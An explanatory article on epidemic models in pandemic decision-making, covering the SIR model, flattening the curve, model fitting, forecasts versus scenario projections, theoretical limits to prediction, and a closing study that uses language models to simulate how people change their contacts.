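# Epidemic models in pandemic decisions, and the limits of forecasting for public health

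## Epidemic models and the questions governments put to them

An epidemic model is a mathematical description of how an infection spreads through a population. Governments use these models to judge how far an outbreak has spread and how much worse it may get, and to compare possible measures, such as closing schools or sending vaccine abroad. The theory is about a century old. Modellers advised officials on foot-and-mouth disease in 2001 and on Ebola in 2014, before their curves appeared on front pages during the Covid-19 pandemic.

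Most of the quantities in the Covid-19 debates, from the "R number" to the herd immunity threshold, come from one small model with three equations. The model is too crude for hospital planning, but much larger simulations use the same logic, and a reader who has worked through it can follow most of the arguments about them.

### The SIR model

Kermack and McKendrick (1927), in *A Contribution to the Mathematical Theory of Epidemics*, wanted to know why epidemics stop. The usual explanations were that the disease had run out of people to infect or that the germ had lost its virulence. They showed that an epidemic can end without either. In the simplest version of their theory everyone belongs to one of three groups: susceptible people (S), who can catch the disease, infected people (I), who can pass it on, and recovered people (R), who can do neither. The recovered group also takes in the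 dead. If each letter stands for a share of the population, the equations are:

```
dS/dt = −βSI
dI/dt = βSI − γI
dR/dt = γI
```

The left-hand sides are rates of change per day. The term βSI is the daily flow of new infections, which moves people from the susceptible group to the infected one. β (beta) is the number of people an infected person would infect each day if everybody were susceptible, so it depends on both how many contacts people have and how easily a contact transmits the disease. Multiplying by S leaves out contacts with people who are already infected or immune. The term γI is the daily flow of recoveries. If people stay infectious for five days on average, γ (gamma) is one fifth, or 0.2 per day.

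These lines rest on two strong assumptions: everyone mixes with everyone else at the same rate, and one infection gives complete immunity. Kermack and McKendrick's full theory was less rigid, since it let infectiousness vary over the course of an illness. Diekmann, Inaba and Thieme (2025), in *Mathematical epidemiology of infectious diseases*, complain that later writers often credit the 1927 paper with only the SIR model.

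At the start of an outbreak nearly everyone is susceptible, so one case infects β people a day for 1/γ days, or β/γ people in all. This ratio is the basic reproduction number, R0, the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune and nobody has yet acted against the disease. (The R here is unrelated to the R for recovered people.) Eubank, Eckstrand and colleagues (2020), in *Commentary on Ferguson, et al., “Impact of Non-pharmaceutical Interventions”*, point out that R0 depends on the weather and on how people behave as well as on the virus, so the same virus can have different R0 values in different places.

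Once people start to recover or change their habits, the relevant measure is the effective reproduction number, Rt, which in this model equals βS/γ at the current values of β and S. Infections rise while Rt is above 1 and fall while it is below 1. Governments can lower Rt through any of the three terms. Vaccines reduce S, treatments that shorten the infectious period raise γ, and distancing lowers β.

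While S is still close to 1, the second equation reduces to dI/dt = (β − γ)I. Infections then grow exponentially at a daily rate r = γ(R0 − 1), with a doubling time of ln 2/r, or roughly 0.69/r days. For the first weeks of an outbreak, a planner may need little else. Brouwer, Eisenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Infectious disease modeling for public health practice*, recommend a simple doubling-time calculation for the period before a disease reaches an area. With a doubling time of 3.5 days, they projected 4,100 reported cases a day six weeks, or twelve doublings, after the first infection. The projection is sensitive to the doubling time. Three days would give about 16,000 cases a day, and four days about 1,450.

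Growth slows as S shrinks. Infections peak when each case infects exactly one other person, which happens at S = 1/R0. By then a share 1 − 1/R0 of the population, called the herd immunity threshold, has caught the disease. A government would have to immunise the same share in advance to prevent an outbreak, so the lecture notes *Stochastic epidemics in a homogeneous community* (2018) call it the critical vaccination coverage. The share of people still infected at the peak is 1 − (1 + ln R0)/R0, a formula that *Daily Profile of COVID-19 Infections in Germany, throughout the Pandemic* (2025) obtains by dividing the second equation by the first and integrating.

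Reaching the threshold does not end the epidemic. A great many people are infectious at that moment, and although each of them now infects fewer than one other on average, the total keeps climbing. The share z who catch the disease by the end, which modellers call the final size, satisfies

```
1 − z = e^(−R0·z)
```

Diekmann and colleagues read this as a consistency condition. The left side is the share of people who escape infection, and it must equal the right side, which is the chance that any one person escapes an epidemic in which a share z of the population falls ill. The equation can't be rearranged to isolate z, so a computer finds it by trial. But the equation does show that z can never reach 1, so some people always escape infection, which was Kermack and McKendrick's answer to their own question.

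### A worked example, and "flattening the curve"

If R0 = 2.5 and the infectious period is five days, then γ = 0.2 and β = 0.5. If people halve their contacts and keep them halved until the epidemic ends, β also halves, and 1.25 replaces 2.5 in every formula.

| | Normal contacts | Contacts halved |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction number at the start | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Early growth per day | 0.3 | 0.05 |
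| Doubling time | 2.3 days | 13.9 days |
| Share ever infected when the peak comes | 60% | 20% |
| Share infected at the peak | 23% | 2% |
| Share infected by the end | 89% | 37% |

Halving contacts cuts total infections by somewhat more than half, but it cuts the peak by a factor of eleven. In a city of one million, the number of people infected at the same time would peak at about 21,000 instead of about 233,000. If one infected person in 200 is in intensive care at any moment, the city would need almost 1,200 beds at the peak of the uncontrolled epidemic and just over 100 at the peak of the controlled one, so 150 beds would be enough only if contacts were halved.

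This arithmetic underlies the best-known picture of early 2020. *The coronavirus response* (2020) describes its standard form: a tall "do nothing" curve, a lower and later curve, and a line across both showing estimated healthcare capacity. The message was persuasive because people could accept it without believing that the virus could be stopped. Seeing half as many people was a measure they could easily imagine, and it brought relief far greater than the effort involved. A slower epidemic also gave hospitals time to add beds.

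The amount of relief depends on where the reproduction number starts and ends. Thompson (2020), in *Epidemiological models are important tools for guiding COVID-19 interventions*, drew the same picture with values of 3 and 2. By the formulas above, the peak falls from 30% to 15%, but the total infected falls only from 94% to 80%. Eubank and colleagues say in general that flattening hardly changes how many people eventually catch the disease. That is fair for a drop from 3 to 2, but not for a drop to 1.25, because the final size falls steeply as the reproduction number nears 1.

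The picture also did not show how long the low curve would last. At a growth rate of 0.3 a day, infections increase tenfold in under eight days, but at 0.05 a day this takes 46 days, so the low curve lasts many months. When it ends, 63% of people are still susceptible, so if they go back to normal, Rt is 2.5 × 0.63, or about 1.6. If any infection remains or arrives from elsewhere, a second wave follows and brings the total infected to just over three-quarters of the population.

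It was also unclear whether flattening the curve would keep demand within hospital capacity. Thompson summarises a model of the United Kingdom by Davies and colleagues in which an uncontrolled epidemic infected 85% of the population and, at its peak, required 25 to 80 times the normal number of intensive care beds. Even an elevenfold cut in that peak would leave hospitals with two to seven times as many intensive care patients as beds. Davies and colleagues found that a twelve-week package of school closures, distancing and shielding, short of a full lockdown, would delay the peak by three to eight weeks, but patients would still overwhelm intensive care.

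The other strategy of 2020 was suppression, which means pushing Rt below 1 so that infections shrink. Eubank and colleagues compare flattening the curve to a controlled burn, which uses up fuel as it goes, and suppression to putting out the flames while embers may still glow. Suppression spares far more people in the short run. But it leaves nearly everyone susceptible, so Rt returns to its old value when the measures end, and its benefit lasts only if a vaccine or treatment arrives in the meantime or the virus disappears everywhere at once.

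### What other kinds of model add and give up

Compartmental models use equations to describe how people move between groups, and the SIR model is the smallest of them. The most common extension, SEIR, adds a group E (exposed) for people who are infected but cannot yet infect others. This delay slows the epidemic but does not change its final size, which depends only on R0. With R0 still at 2.5 and a latent period of three days before the five infectious days, early growth drops from 0.3 a day to about 0.15, and the doubling time rises to 4.7 days.

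Modellers can also divide each group by age and place. The model of Davies and colleagues split Britain into 186 regions and the population into five-year age bands, and it included chance. Governments can use this detail to ask about closing schools or shielding the old, which the plain SIR model cannot represent. But the number of rates to specify grows with the square of the number of groups, as Eubank and colleagues note, so sixteen age bands require 256 contact rates. Those rates often come from diaries that volunteers kept in another country years earlier, as Holmdahl and Buckee (2020) point out in *Wrong but Useful*, and no diaries from a lockdown were available.

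If a model divides the population finely enough, each person becomes a group of one. It is then an agent-based model, which simulates individual people in households, schools and workplaces. Such a model can represent a rule like "if one member of a household falls ill, the rest stay at home for two weeks", which equations for averages do not capture well. It is also slow to run and hard to calibrate. In *Data-Centric Epidemic Forecasting*, Rodríguez, Kamarthi and colleagues (2022) call using one for forecasting "a non-trivial process" because the results depend heavily on the choice of parameters. The extra detail does not always change the answer. The most famous agent-based study of the pandemic was Imperial College's Report 9. Eubank and colleagues, who build such models themselves, expected its general conclusions to resemble those of a simple compartmental model, because the study represented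 social life in a simple way.

The equations so far describe averages, which are misleading when only a few people are infected. In the SIR model, one case always starts an epidemic if R0 exceeds 1, but in reality the first patient may infect nobody. A branching process models this stage by assigning each infected person a random number of new infections and running the chain many times. If those numbers vary around 2.5 purely by chance (a Poisson distribution), about 11% of single introductions die out without any control measures. If infectious periods also vary as widely as the SIR model's constant recovery rate implies, the figure is 40%. Branching processes are therefore the natural tool for estimating whether contact tracing could end an outbreak. In their basic form they ignore growing immunity, so they stop being useful once a noticeable part of the population has been infected.

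Purely statistical models extrapolate from patterns in data without representing transmission. Holmdahl and Buckee compare this to guessing the next number in a sequence. Their example is the first version of the model from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre in Seattle, which took the shape of the epidemic curve from outbreaks in China and Italy and applied it elsewhere. The approach can work well for forecasts one to a few weeks ahead, and it can use any signal that rises and falls with the disease, including sales data and web searches. It is of little use for predicting the effect of a new measure, because it does not model contacts or infections. It can also fail when the relationship between the signal and the disease changes. Rodríguez and colleagues report that Google Flu Trends, which estimated influenza from search queries, became less accurate as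 people's search habits shifted, and Google eventually shut it down.

### Fitting a model to data

A model describes a particular epidemic only once its parameters have values. Some, such as the length of the infectious period, come from clinical studies. Modellers get the rest by fitting, which means searching for the values that bring the model's curve closest to the recorded one.

Brouwer and colleagues describe how they fitted a model to Covid-19 data from Michigan. They counted cases by the day symptoms began and left out the latest week because reports for it were still coming in. They added a layer to the model that converted infections into reported cases, hospital admissions and deaths, each with its own ratio and delay. For any set of parameters, they could then calculate how probable the recorded counts would be if real counts scattered randomly around the modelled ones. A standard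 search routine adjusted the parameters until that probability, called the likelihood, was as high as possible.

Very different parameters can fit the same data equally well. The clearest example is the reporting rate, the share of infections that appear in official counts. A large population at risk with a low reporting rate produces the same curve of reported cases as a small population with a high one, and Brouwer and colleagues warn that the two cannot be distinguished from case data alone. In a city of one million with an R0 of 2.5 and 100,000 recorded cases, half the population has been infected if officials record one infection in five, and the epidemic is close to its peak. If they record one in two, only a fifth has been infected, and the city is a third of the way to the herd immunity threshold. Antibody surveys can settle the matter, but there were few of them in the spring of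 2020. Holmdahl and Buckee advised readers to distrust models that relied on confirmed cases and to trust hospital admissions and deaths somewhat more.

Modelers infer R0 from an outbreak's observed growth rate, which requires an assumption about how long one infection takes to lead to the next. In the SIR model with five infectious days, growth of 0.3 a day implies an R0 of 2.5 and a herd immunity threshold of 60%. A model that adds a three-day latent period fits the early case curve equally well, but implies an R0 of about 4.8 and a threshold of 79%.

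A close fit therefore proves less than it seems to, as Kermack and McKendrick knew. A curve from their theory fit weekly plague deaths in Bombay in 1905 and 1906 well, but people caught plague from rats through fleas. Kermack and McKendrick listed five assumptions behind the calculation, said that none was strictly true, and warned readers not to draw conclusions about the constants.

Modellers can show this ambiguity in their results. For April 2021, Brouwer and colleagues drew 500 combinations of the parameter values that the data could not determine, fitted the remaining parameters to each, and kept every version that matched the previous six weeks reasonably well. Assuming unchanged transmission, these versions projected between 4,600 and 30,700 reported cases a day in Michigan four weeks later, with a median of 14,200. Some showed explosive growth and others an epidemic already burning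 out. Published intervals are often narrower because, as Holmdahl and Buckee observe, they usually show only one kind of uncertainty and seldom account for the possibility that the model's structure is wrong.

### Four products and four kinds of test

Modellers can use the same fitted model to answer quite different questions, and the press tends to call all the answers forecasts. Modellers also differ in their terms. The workshop report *Redefining pandemic preparedness* records Marc Baguelin of Imperial College London describing how the terms are used in SPI-M-O, the modelling group that reports to the British government's scientific advisers. In that group, a "projection" extends present conditions unchanged, while a "scenario" changes them. American modelling projects commonly use "scenario projection" for both. Four products are worth distinguishing whatever their labels, because evidence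 that a model is good at one may not apply to the others.

A nowcast estimates current figures, such as how many people fell ill this week. Because reports arrive late, the counts for the most recent days are too low. *Regional now- and forecasting for data reported with delay* (2022) arranges the reports in a table with a row for each day and a column for each length of delay. The latest rows are partly empty, and the model fills the gaps from the pattern of earlier delays. If 40% of cases are usually reported within three days, 200 reports by the third day suggest a final total of about 500. Forecasters can check an estimate of reported cases a few weeks later, when the late reports have come in. A nowcast of all infections, including those that are never reported, needs an outside check such as a blood survey.

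A government that asks "How many beds will our hospitals need in two weeks?" is asking for a forecast, an unconditional statement of what will happen. Runge, Shea and colleagues (2024), in *Scenario design for infectious disease projections*, stress that because a forecast is unconditional, its stated probabilities must account for every uncertainty, including what the government and the public will do. The forecast can then be tested directly against events, though a single forecast reveals very little, since an outcome given a 10% chance should occur one time in ten. Evaluators need to collect many forecasts, check how often outcomes fall inside the stated intervals, compare the forecasts with a naive rule such as "next week will be like this week", and use a score that rewards both accuracy and honest uncertainty, such as the weighted interval score.

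Epidemic forecasts, unlike weather forecasts, can change the outcome they predict. *On the role of data, statistics and decisions in a pandemic* (2022) notes that when an alarming prediction leads a government to act, the prediction does not come true. Over two weeks this effect is usually small, because people entering hospital were infected some time earlier. Over three months it can outweigh all other factors.

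A minister who asks "What would happen to hospital admissions this winter if we offered the vaccine to younger children?" needs a scenario projection, which estimates what would happen if stated assumptions held. *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse* (Kerr, Borchering and colleagues, 2025) reports that such projections supported the decision to extend vaccination to children aged five to eleven. They came from the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which pools the work of many teams. The paper also explains that scenario projections are hard to check because their assumptions almost never hold in full, so a gap between projection and outcome may reflect either a bad model or conditions that differed from the assumptions.

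A fair test of a projection checks how close its assumptions came to what happened, and then how well the model did given those assumptions. The Michigan projections show how easily such a test can go wrong. Along with the median of 14,200 cases a day, Brouwer and colleagues projected 21,900 if transmission rose by a quarter and 7,400 if it fell by a quarter. The actual counts matched a 45% fall in transmission, a scenario they added in hindsight. That scenario is useful for explaining the spring of 2021, but it is weak evidence that the model can predict, because a modeller who is free to choose the transmission rate can match many outcomes.

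For decisions, the ranking of the options may matter more than the absolute numbers. Runge and colleagues argue that the most useful design crosses a choice with an uncertainty, for example two vaccination policies with two possible new variants, to see whether the same policy does better under both. By their count, six of the hub's first 17 rounds had that form. They add that if the scenarios cover the important uncertainties and someone assigns a probability to each, the weighted set becomes a forecast and can be tested like any other. In practice modellers seldom assign the probabilities, and a "reasonable worst case" without one is easy to mistake for a prediction.

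Answering the question "How many deaths did the lockdown prevent?" requires a counterfactual estimate, which is a model's estimate of what would have happened under a different decision. *An Integrated Framework for Process-Driven Model Construction in Disease Ecology* (2017) illustrates the method with the British foot-and-mouth epidemic of 2001, after which Ferguson and colleagues compared the actual course of the disease under culling with a simulated course without culling. Unlike a scenario, which may still come true, a counterfactual describes something that did not happen, so its outcome can never be observed.

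Simulations make it easy to compare an outbreak with and without a control measure. *An agent-based model of COVID-19 in the food industry* (2025) paired each simulated outbreak among workers with one that differed only in the measure used. Moderate physical distancing prevented about ten symptomatic infections on average, but in one pair it prevented 45. A real workplace outbreak happens only once, either with the measure or without it. The same problem arises in medicine with individual patients. *Making predictions under interventions* (2024), a study of heart disease in New Zealand, notes that researchers can check factual predictions against data, but counterfactual predictions rest on assumptions that nobody can verify.

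A model's perfect match to the recorded epidemic is weak evidence that it correctly estimates how many lives a lockdown saved. Suppose infections fall in the week a lockdown begins. One model may attribute the fall to the order and another to people who had already decided to stay at home. Both can reproduce the recorded curve exactly, yet give very different estimates of the lives the order saved. To tell them apart, researchers have to look beyond the curve. They can compare places that acted at different times or not at all, check records of when people stopped moving about, and test how much the estimate shifts when an assumption changes.

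## Theoretical limits on predicting an epidemic

When a forecast fails, the model may have been poor, or the epidemic may have been impossible to predict that far ahead by any method. Theorists try to separate these explanations by working out what even a good model could not do. Some of the obstacles they have found are much more serious than others. Better data would reduce some of them, and ordinary simulation avoids another. Only changes in people's behaviour, which are partly a response to the forecasts themselves, have no dependable remedy.

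### How small errors grow

While an epidemic grows exponentially at a rate r per day, infections after t days equal the starting number times e^(rt). If the estimate of r is off by a small amount d, the forecast is off by a factor of e^(dt). Suppose the true growth rate is 0.12 a day, but a forecaster estimates 0.10. The two rates mean doubling times of 5.8 and 6.9 days, which are hard to tell apart in noisy counts.

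| Days ahead | Daily infections at 0.10 | Daily infections at 0.12 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 406 | 537 | 1.3 |
| 60 | 40,000 | 134,000 | 3.3 |
| 90 | 810,000 | 4.9 million | 6.0 |

Only a very large country could reach the figures in the last row, and growing immunity would slow both curves before then. A wrong starting number causes less error than a wrong growth rate. If the forecast starts from 100 when the true figure is 120, it is too low by the same proportion at every later date.

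How much the error matters also depends on what a planner needs to predict. Infections grow a thousandfold in 69 days at the lower rate and in 58 days at the higher one, so an estimate of roughly when the hospitals will fill would be off by eleven or twelve days. An estimate of the number of patients on a given day three months ahead would be off by a factor of six.

With an error of 0.02 per day in the growth rate, the forecast stays within a factor of two for 35 days. Halving the error doubles that period. Weather forecasters gain less from reducing error because the atmosphere is chaotic. Errors in its starting state grow exponentially, so each halving extends the forecast by only the same few days. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, compare epidemics to the weather but note that epidemics are not chaotic in this sense. Astronomers can predict much further ahead than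 epidemic or weather forecasters. Manrubia, in *The Uncertain Future in How a Virus Spreads*, gives the example of a total solar eclipse on 26 April 3000, whose predicted path is undisputed.

All this assumes that the growth rate is constant. In a real epidemic it changes, and the forecaster has to predict how from a few weeks of data.

### What early data cannot settle

Castro and colleagues tried to locate the peak of Spain's first Covid-19 wave using only data up to 29 March 2020. They added a fourth group to the SIR model, for susceptible people in confinement. People enter it at a rate q per day and leave it at a rate p, because they have essential jobs or ignore the rules. In the long run a share p/(p + q) of susceptible people remains exposed, so the reproduction number settles at

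```
R0 · p/(p + q)
```

If the reproduction number during a lockdown is below 1, the epidemic shrinks. If it is above 1, infections keep growing exponentially, but at a slower rate, until immunity stops them. Growth slows in both cases while people are moving into confinement, so a slowdown is weak evidence that a lockdown will work.

The model matched the Spanish data well, but some of the parameter combinations that fitted led to a peak and others to renewed growth. The estimated probability of a peak was only 26%, yet active cases peaked around 18 April. This outcome alone is not a fair test of the forecast, because Spain closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, the day after the data ended, which the model could not include. The end of the epidemic was still hard to predict after the peak. With data up to 9 May, the estimated date when active cases would fall below 1,000 was uncertain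 by about three months.

Castro and colleagues also make the stronger claim that better data would not solve the problem. They generated an error-free epidemic from their own equations, with confinement too weak to stop it, and fitted the model to the growth phase. The fitted model still produced a wide range of possible futures. However, it gave only a 3% probability to the wrong conclusion, that confinement would succeed, so it did well on the main question. The fitting method also allowed for random scatter that the artificial data did not contain. The parameters, which came from the Spanish fit, imply an R0 of about 20, far above realistic values for the virus, probably because official records were slow to list recoveries. The Spanish case is good evidence that a bending curve is ambiguous when the reproduction number is near 1, and scored Covid-19 forecasts did lose accuracy near turning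 points. But the Spanish case is weaker evidence about how far ahead a better-informed model could predict.

Even data from a complete outbreak may not be enough to determine R0 or how long people were infectious. Shayak, Jahedi and Yorke (2026), in *Ambiguity in identifying parameters of an SIR model*, prove that for any R0 above 1 there is an SIR epidemic with the same average date and the same spread over time as a given outbreak. They also fitted the model to New York City's Omicron wave of 2021–22. One fit had an infectious period of 2.9 days and an R0 of 1.5, and the other had an infectious period of 25.6 days and an R0 of 5.5. Their errors were 6.4% and 5.9%, and the two curves nearly coincide. Early growth is about 0.17 a day in both, because the longer infectious period offsets the higher R0. But the first fit implies that 59% of the population at risk caught the variant, with a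 herd immunity threshold of 34%, while the second implies that almost everyone at risk caught it, with a threshold of 82%.

In principle, the tail of the curve can distinguish the two New York fits. Shayak and colleagues show that a complete, noise-free curve determines both parameters, through the ratio of the final rate of decline to the initial rate of growth. Infections eventually fall at a rate of 0.13 per day in one fit and 0.04 per day in the other. But counts in the tail are small and noisy, and by the time it appears the outbreak is nearly over. Clinical evidence is more useful, since a study of how long patients shed virus can rule out an infectious period of 26 days. The ambiguity is therefore worst for a new disease, before such studies exist.

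An undetermined parameter makes a forecast unreliable only if the values that fit the data lead to different predictions. The two New York fits were interchangeable for projecting case counts but not for planning how many people to vaccinate. In Spain, the competing fits gave similar results for March but different ones for April. In *Why is it easier to predict the epidemic curve*, Keliger and Horváth (2026) prove that a model of a large contact network can predict the curve of infections reliably even if its estimate of who meets whom is badly wrong. Their proof assumes that people can catch the disease repeatedly, that chance plays no part and that behaviour does not change, so it does not rule out other sources of error.

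### Chance, and networks too large to calculate

Chance events, such as whether an infected person goes to a wedding, limit forecasts of an epidemic even when every parameter is known. Drake (2005), in *Limits to Forecasting Precision for Outbreaks of Directly Transmitted Diseases*, studied how this randomness limits predictions of an outbreak's final size. In a branching process where each case infects 0.8 others on average, with purely random (Poisson) variation, an outbreak from one case reaches five people on average, with a standard deviation of ten that no further study of the disease would reduce. The first patient infects nobody in 45% of these outbreaks.

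The randomness averages out as numbers grow, so chance matters much less in the middle of a national wave. A hundred separate introductions of the same disease would produce about 500 cases with a standard deviation of 100, or 20%. Chance can also make one feature of an epidemic hard to predict while leaving another predictable. *Fundamental Limits to the Precision of Early Warning Systems for Epidemics* (Drake, 2005) cites research on meningitis in which the seasonal Harmattan winds predicted the timing of epidemics but not their size.

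Scarpino and Petri (2017), in *On the predictability of infectious disease outbreaks*, looked for a limit in the case records themselves, without assuming any model of transmission. They used permutation entropy, which measures how varied the ups and downs of a series are. Take every run of d consecutive weeks and note only the order of the values, from lowest to highest. Three weeks can come in six orders. If p is the share of runs showing a given order, then

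```
H = −Σ p·log p / log(d!)
predictability = 1 − H
```

Scores range from 0 for pure noise, in which all six possible orders of three values are equally common, to 1 for a steadily rising series, which has only one order. Weekly counts of 3, 5, 9, 14, 11 and 8 contain four overlapping three-week runs, two of which have the same order, and score 0.42.

Scarpino and Petri applied the measure to more than 25 years of weekly American records for nine diseases, including measles, influenza and gonorrhoea. Most single outbreaks were about as predictable as simulated SIR epidemics, or more so. But predictability fell as the stretch of data grew longer, whereas in systems with fixed rules, even chaotic ones, more data normally leaves predictability the same or improves it. They argue that the rules of an epidemic change as people move, viruses evolve and vaccines arrive. After measles vaccination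 began in Texas, the pattern of cases became measurably less predictable. A model that does well on average over thirty years of records may therefore be a poor choice for forecasting next winter.

Scarpino and Petri's "entropy barrier" lies beyond the single outbreak, so their study is more encouraging about forecasting within an outbreak than its reputation as a proof of limits suggests. It is also not a mathematical proof. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), a review, points out that earlier approaches linked entropy to predictability indirectly, for example through a mathematical inequality, whereas Scarpino and Petri define predictability as the complement of entropy. The measure also ignores size. Counts of 3, 5 and 9 have the same rank order as counts of 3, 500 and 90,000, so a high score does not mean that a hospital can predict how many beds it will need. A forecaster who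 knows about vaccination or travel also has more information than the case counts alone provide.

A person's probability of infection can be hard to compute even if the forecaster knows every contact in a town and the exact chance of transmission across each. The direct method is to list every combination of contacts that might transmit the disease, then add up the probabilities of those that link the first case to that person. With 300 contacts there are 2^300 combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. *Finding an individual's probability of infection in an SIR network is NP-hard* (2010) proves that no efficient method works for every network unless a whole class of notoriously difficult problems can also be solved efficiently, which most computer scientists doubt.

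*Fundamental limitations on efficiently forecasting certain epidemic measures in network models* (Rosenkrantz and colleagues, 2022) extends this to quantities that governments ask about, such as the probability that infections will peak at a given time or that at least a given number of people will be infected by then. An efficient method for calculating these could also efficiently count the solutions of any logical formula, which is widely believed to be impossible. Members of the team told the University of Virginia Biocomplexity Institute (*Simulation-based Forecasts Best, Study Finds*) that they had expected the difficulty to appear only over long periods and were surprised to find it two or three time steps ahead.

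The theorem matters little for planning, because it concerns exact answers for the worst possible networks, and a planner needs neither. If 1,000 of 10,000 simulated epidemics overwhelm the hospitals, the estimated probability is 10%, give or take about 0.3 percentage points. That margin of error is far smaller than the uncertainty about people's contacts. The researchers ruled out a general formula that would make simulation unnecessary, and they too concluded that detailed simulation is the most feasible way to make such forecasts.

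### Unequal risk and smaller epidemics

A model can also be wrong in a consistent direction. The epidemiologist Paul McKeigue and the statistician Simon Wood argue that this happened with the British Covid-19 models in 2020. The modellers warned that an uncontrolled first wave would infect more than 80% of the population, using models that treated everyone within an age band as equally susceptible and equally connected. McKeigue and Wood object that real epidemics infect the most susceptible and most connected people first, which makes the epidemic much smaller. They note that in most European countries no more than 10% of people caught the virus in the first wave, whatever the restrictions.

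The mathematics behind the objection is sound. Suppose people vary in how easily they catch the disease. As the epidemic proceeds, those still susceptible are fewer and also, on average, harder to infect. If susceptibility follows a gamma distribution (a common choice for positive quantities with a long upper tail) and c is its standard deviation divided by its mean, then

```
Rt = R0 · S^(1 + c²)
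```

With c = 0, this is the ordinary SIR model. With c = 1, the most susceptible fifth of the population carries about half the risk. Once 37% of people have caught the disease, the remaining 63% are on average 63% as susceptible as the original population, so with an R0 of 2.5 the reproduction number is 2.5 × 0.63 × 0.63, or about 1. The table also uses an R0 of 2.5 and assumes, as in the earlier example, that one infected person in 200 is in intensive care.

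| | c = 0 | c = 1 | c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share infected when the peak comes | 60% | 37% | 17% |
| Share infected at the peak | 23% | 14% | 6% |
| Share infected by the end | 89% | 60% | 29% |
| Intensive care beds needed per million people | 1,170 | 680 | 300 |

Differences in the number of contacts have a stronger effect, because people with more contacts are more likely both to catch the infection and to spread it. If contacts vary with c = 1, the threshold is about 26%.

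So an 80% infection rate was probably too high for an uncontrolled epidemic. But the bottom row of the table suggests that a lower rate alone would not have prevented a shortage of hospital beds. A city with 150 beds per million people would run out even with c = 2. McKeigue and Wood separately argue that the modellers also exaggerated severity, by assuming that about 2% of infected people would need critical care, far more than the proportion who entered it. Halving the severity would halve every figure in the bottom row. However, critical care admissions understate need, because many old and frail patients died in care homes or on ordinary wards.

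Unequal risk is a much less plausible explanation for why the first wave stopped at 10%. For that to be the natural threshold with an R0 of 2.5, c would have to be about 2.8 for susceptibility or 2 for contacts. The infection curve cannot confirm such values, because a very unequal population living normally can produce the same curve as an equal one staying at home. Many Europeans cut their contacts before any order or without one, so the small first waves in lightly restricted countries do not show what would have happened if nobody had reacted.

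Britain's second wave also killed more people than its first, which would be surprising if the first had ended because the virus ran out of people who were easy to infect. The most exposed people in October may have been different from those in March. For example, a student who spent the spring at a parent's house could have been in a hall of residence by the autumn. But in that case the protection from unequal contacts was temporary, and a government could not have relied on it. McKeigue and Wood have a stronger argument when they complain that the lockdown forecasts relied on a survey of contacts from 2006, and that modellers should have been more open about such assumptions before recommending something so costly.

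### People who react to the epidemic and to the forecast

The University of Illinois reopened its Urbana-Champaign campus in autumn 2020 with the help of an unusually careful model by two of its physicists, Nigel Goldenfeld and Sergei Maslov. According to Quanta Magazine's *The Hard Lessons of Modeling the Coronavirus Pandemic*, the model covered how students study, eat and party, the share of infections without symptoms, and how many virus particles a student emits when shouting in a bar, and it included wide margins for uncertainty. The university planned to test every student twice a week, require masks, trace contacts and notify people through an app. In the model, these measures prevented exponential spread. But by 3 September, a week into the semester, nearly 800 students had tested positive, more than the model had projected by Thanksgiving, and the university suspended all non-essential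 activities.

"What we didn't anticipate was that they would break the law," Goldenfeld told the magazine. Some students had gone to parties after testing positive. Even a few such students can make a plan fail. Suppose testing and isolation limit people who follow the rules to an average of 0.8 new infections each, but one infected person in twenty ignores the rules and infects ten others. The overall average becomes 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 10, or 1.26, which is above 1, so the outbreak grows.

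Goldenfeld says the model was meant to test whether the plan could work, not to predict case numbers. It was a scenario projection that assumed students would isolate when told to. This defence is fair, but the decision to reopen depended on that assumption. Modelling a scenario in which 5% of infected students broke isolation would have been more useful to the university than modelling the physics of shouting.

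At Illinois people behaved worse than a reassuring model assumed. An alarming forecast can fail the other way, because people who believe it take precautions. Imagine a region that would have 10,000 hospital admissions next month if nobody published a forecast, and suppose that every 1,000 admissions in a published forecast frighten people into preventing 600. A forecast of 10,000 then leads to 4,000 admissions, and looks foolish. The only forecast that comes true is the number x for which

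```
x = 10,000 − 0.6x
```

which is 6,250. Self-defeating forecasts are therefore not a logical barrier, at least in this simple case. The trouble is that the forecaster has to know how strongly people will react. If each 1,000 forecast admissions prevent only 300, publishing 6,250 leads to about 8,100. The accurate forecast may also not be the one a health minister wants, since the exaggerated one results in fewer patients.

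Past data are a poor guide to how strongly people and governments react, because the data already include the effects of that reaction. Memon, Su and colleagues (2026), in *EpiWorld*, describe recorded epidemics as partly the result of earlier interventions. For example, a growth rate fitted to data from the spring of 2020 combines the effects of the virus, government orders and public fear.

Modellers have long tried to include behaviour in their equations, usually with a rule such as "contacts fall as deaths rise". *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaced the rule with a language model. The researchers used pre-pandemic diaries in which French people had listed their daily contacts. For each week, they gave the language model a diary, the current restrictions and the state of the epidemic, and it predicted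 which of those contacts the person would still have. They combined the predictions into a table of contacts between age groups and fed it into a transmission model. The resulting hospital admissions were added to the language model's input for the following week.

The answers were realistic on the whole. Average contacts fell from 12.67 a day before the pandemic to between 3.15 and 3.74 in the first lockdown, depending on the language model. An estimate based on mobility data gave 3.44. The overall level still needed correction using hospital records. When the whole period was reconstructed with GPT-4o mini, the model used for the forecasts, the typical correction was a 59% increase.

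Mao and colleagues then made four-week forecasts from 13 successive weeks in the autumn of 2020. The average weighted interval score was 1,298, a large improvement on the 2,443 for the same transmission model with the latest mobility-based contacts held constant. At one week ahead, though, a standard statistical method did just as well. The biggest errors came in forecasts made shortly before the second national lockdown, because the system had no advance information about it. When restrictions tightened after the forecast date, the forecast number of contacts was 50% too high by the fourth week.

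Part of the failure was political, because the language model could estimate how people respond to a lockdown but not whether the government would order one. To remove that problem, Mao and colleagues gave the system the policies that France actually adopted. The average error was then 2.8% at one week and 21.7% at four. The 95% intervals contained 96% of outcomes, so the system's stated uncertainty was about right.

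This is good evidence that modelling behaviour helps for a few weeks, but it comes from one wave in one country, and the language models were trained on text written after 2020. Mao and colleagues hid the dates and the name of the disease, and found that the results hardly changed when they revealed them. This is reassuring only if hiding these details kept the models from recognising the epidemic, since otherwise revealing them would have made no difference. Newer models are much better at reasoning, but their training data includes at least as much about 2020, so a convincing test needs an epidemic that began after their training.

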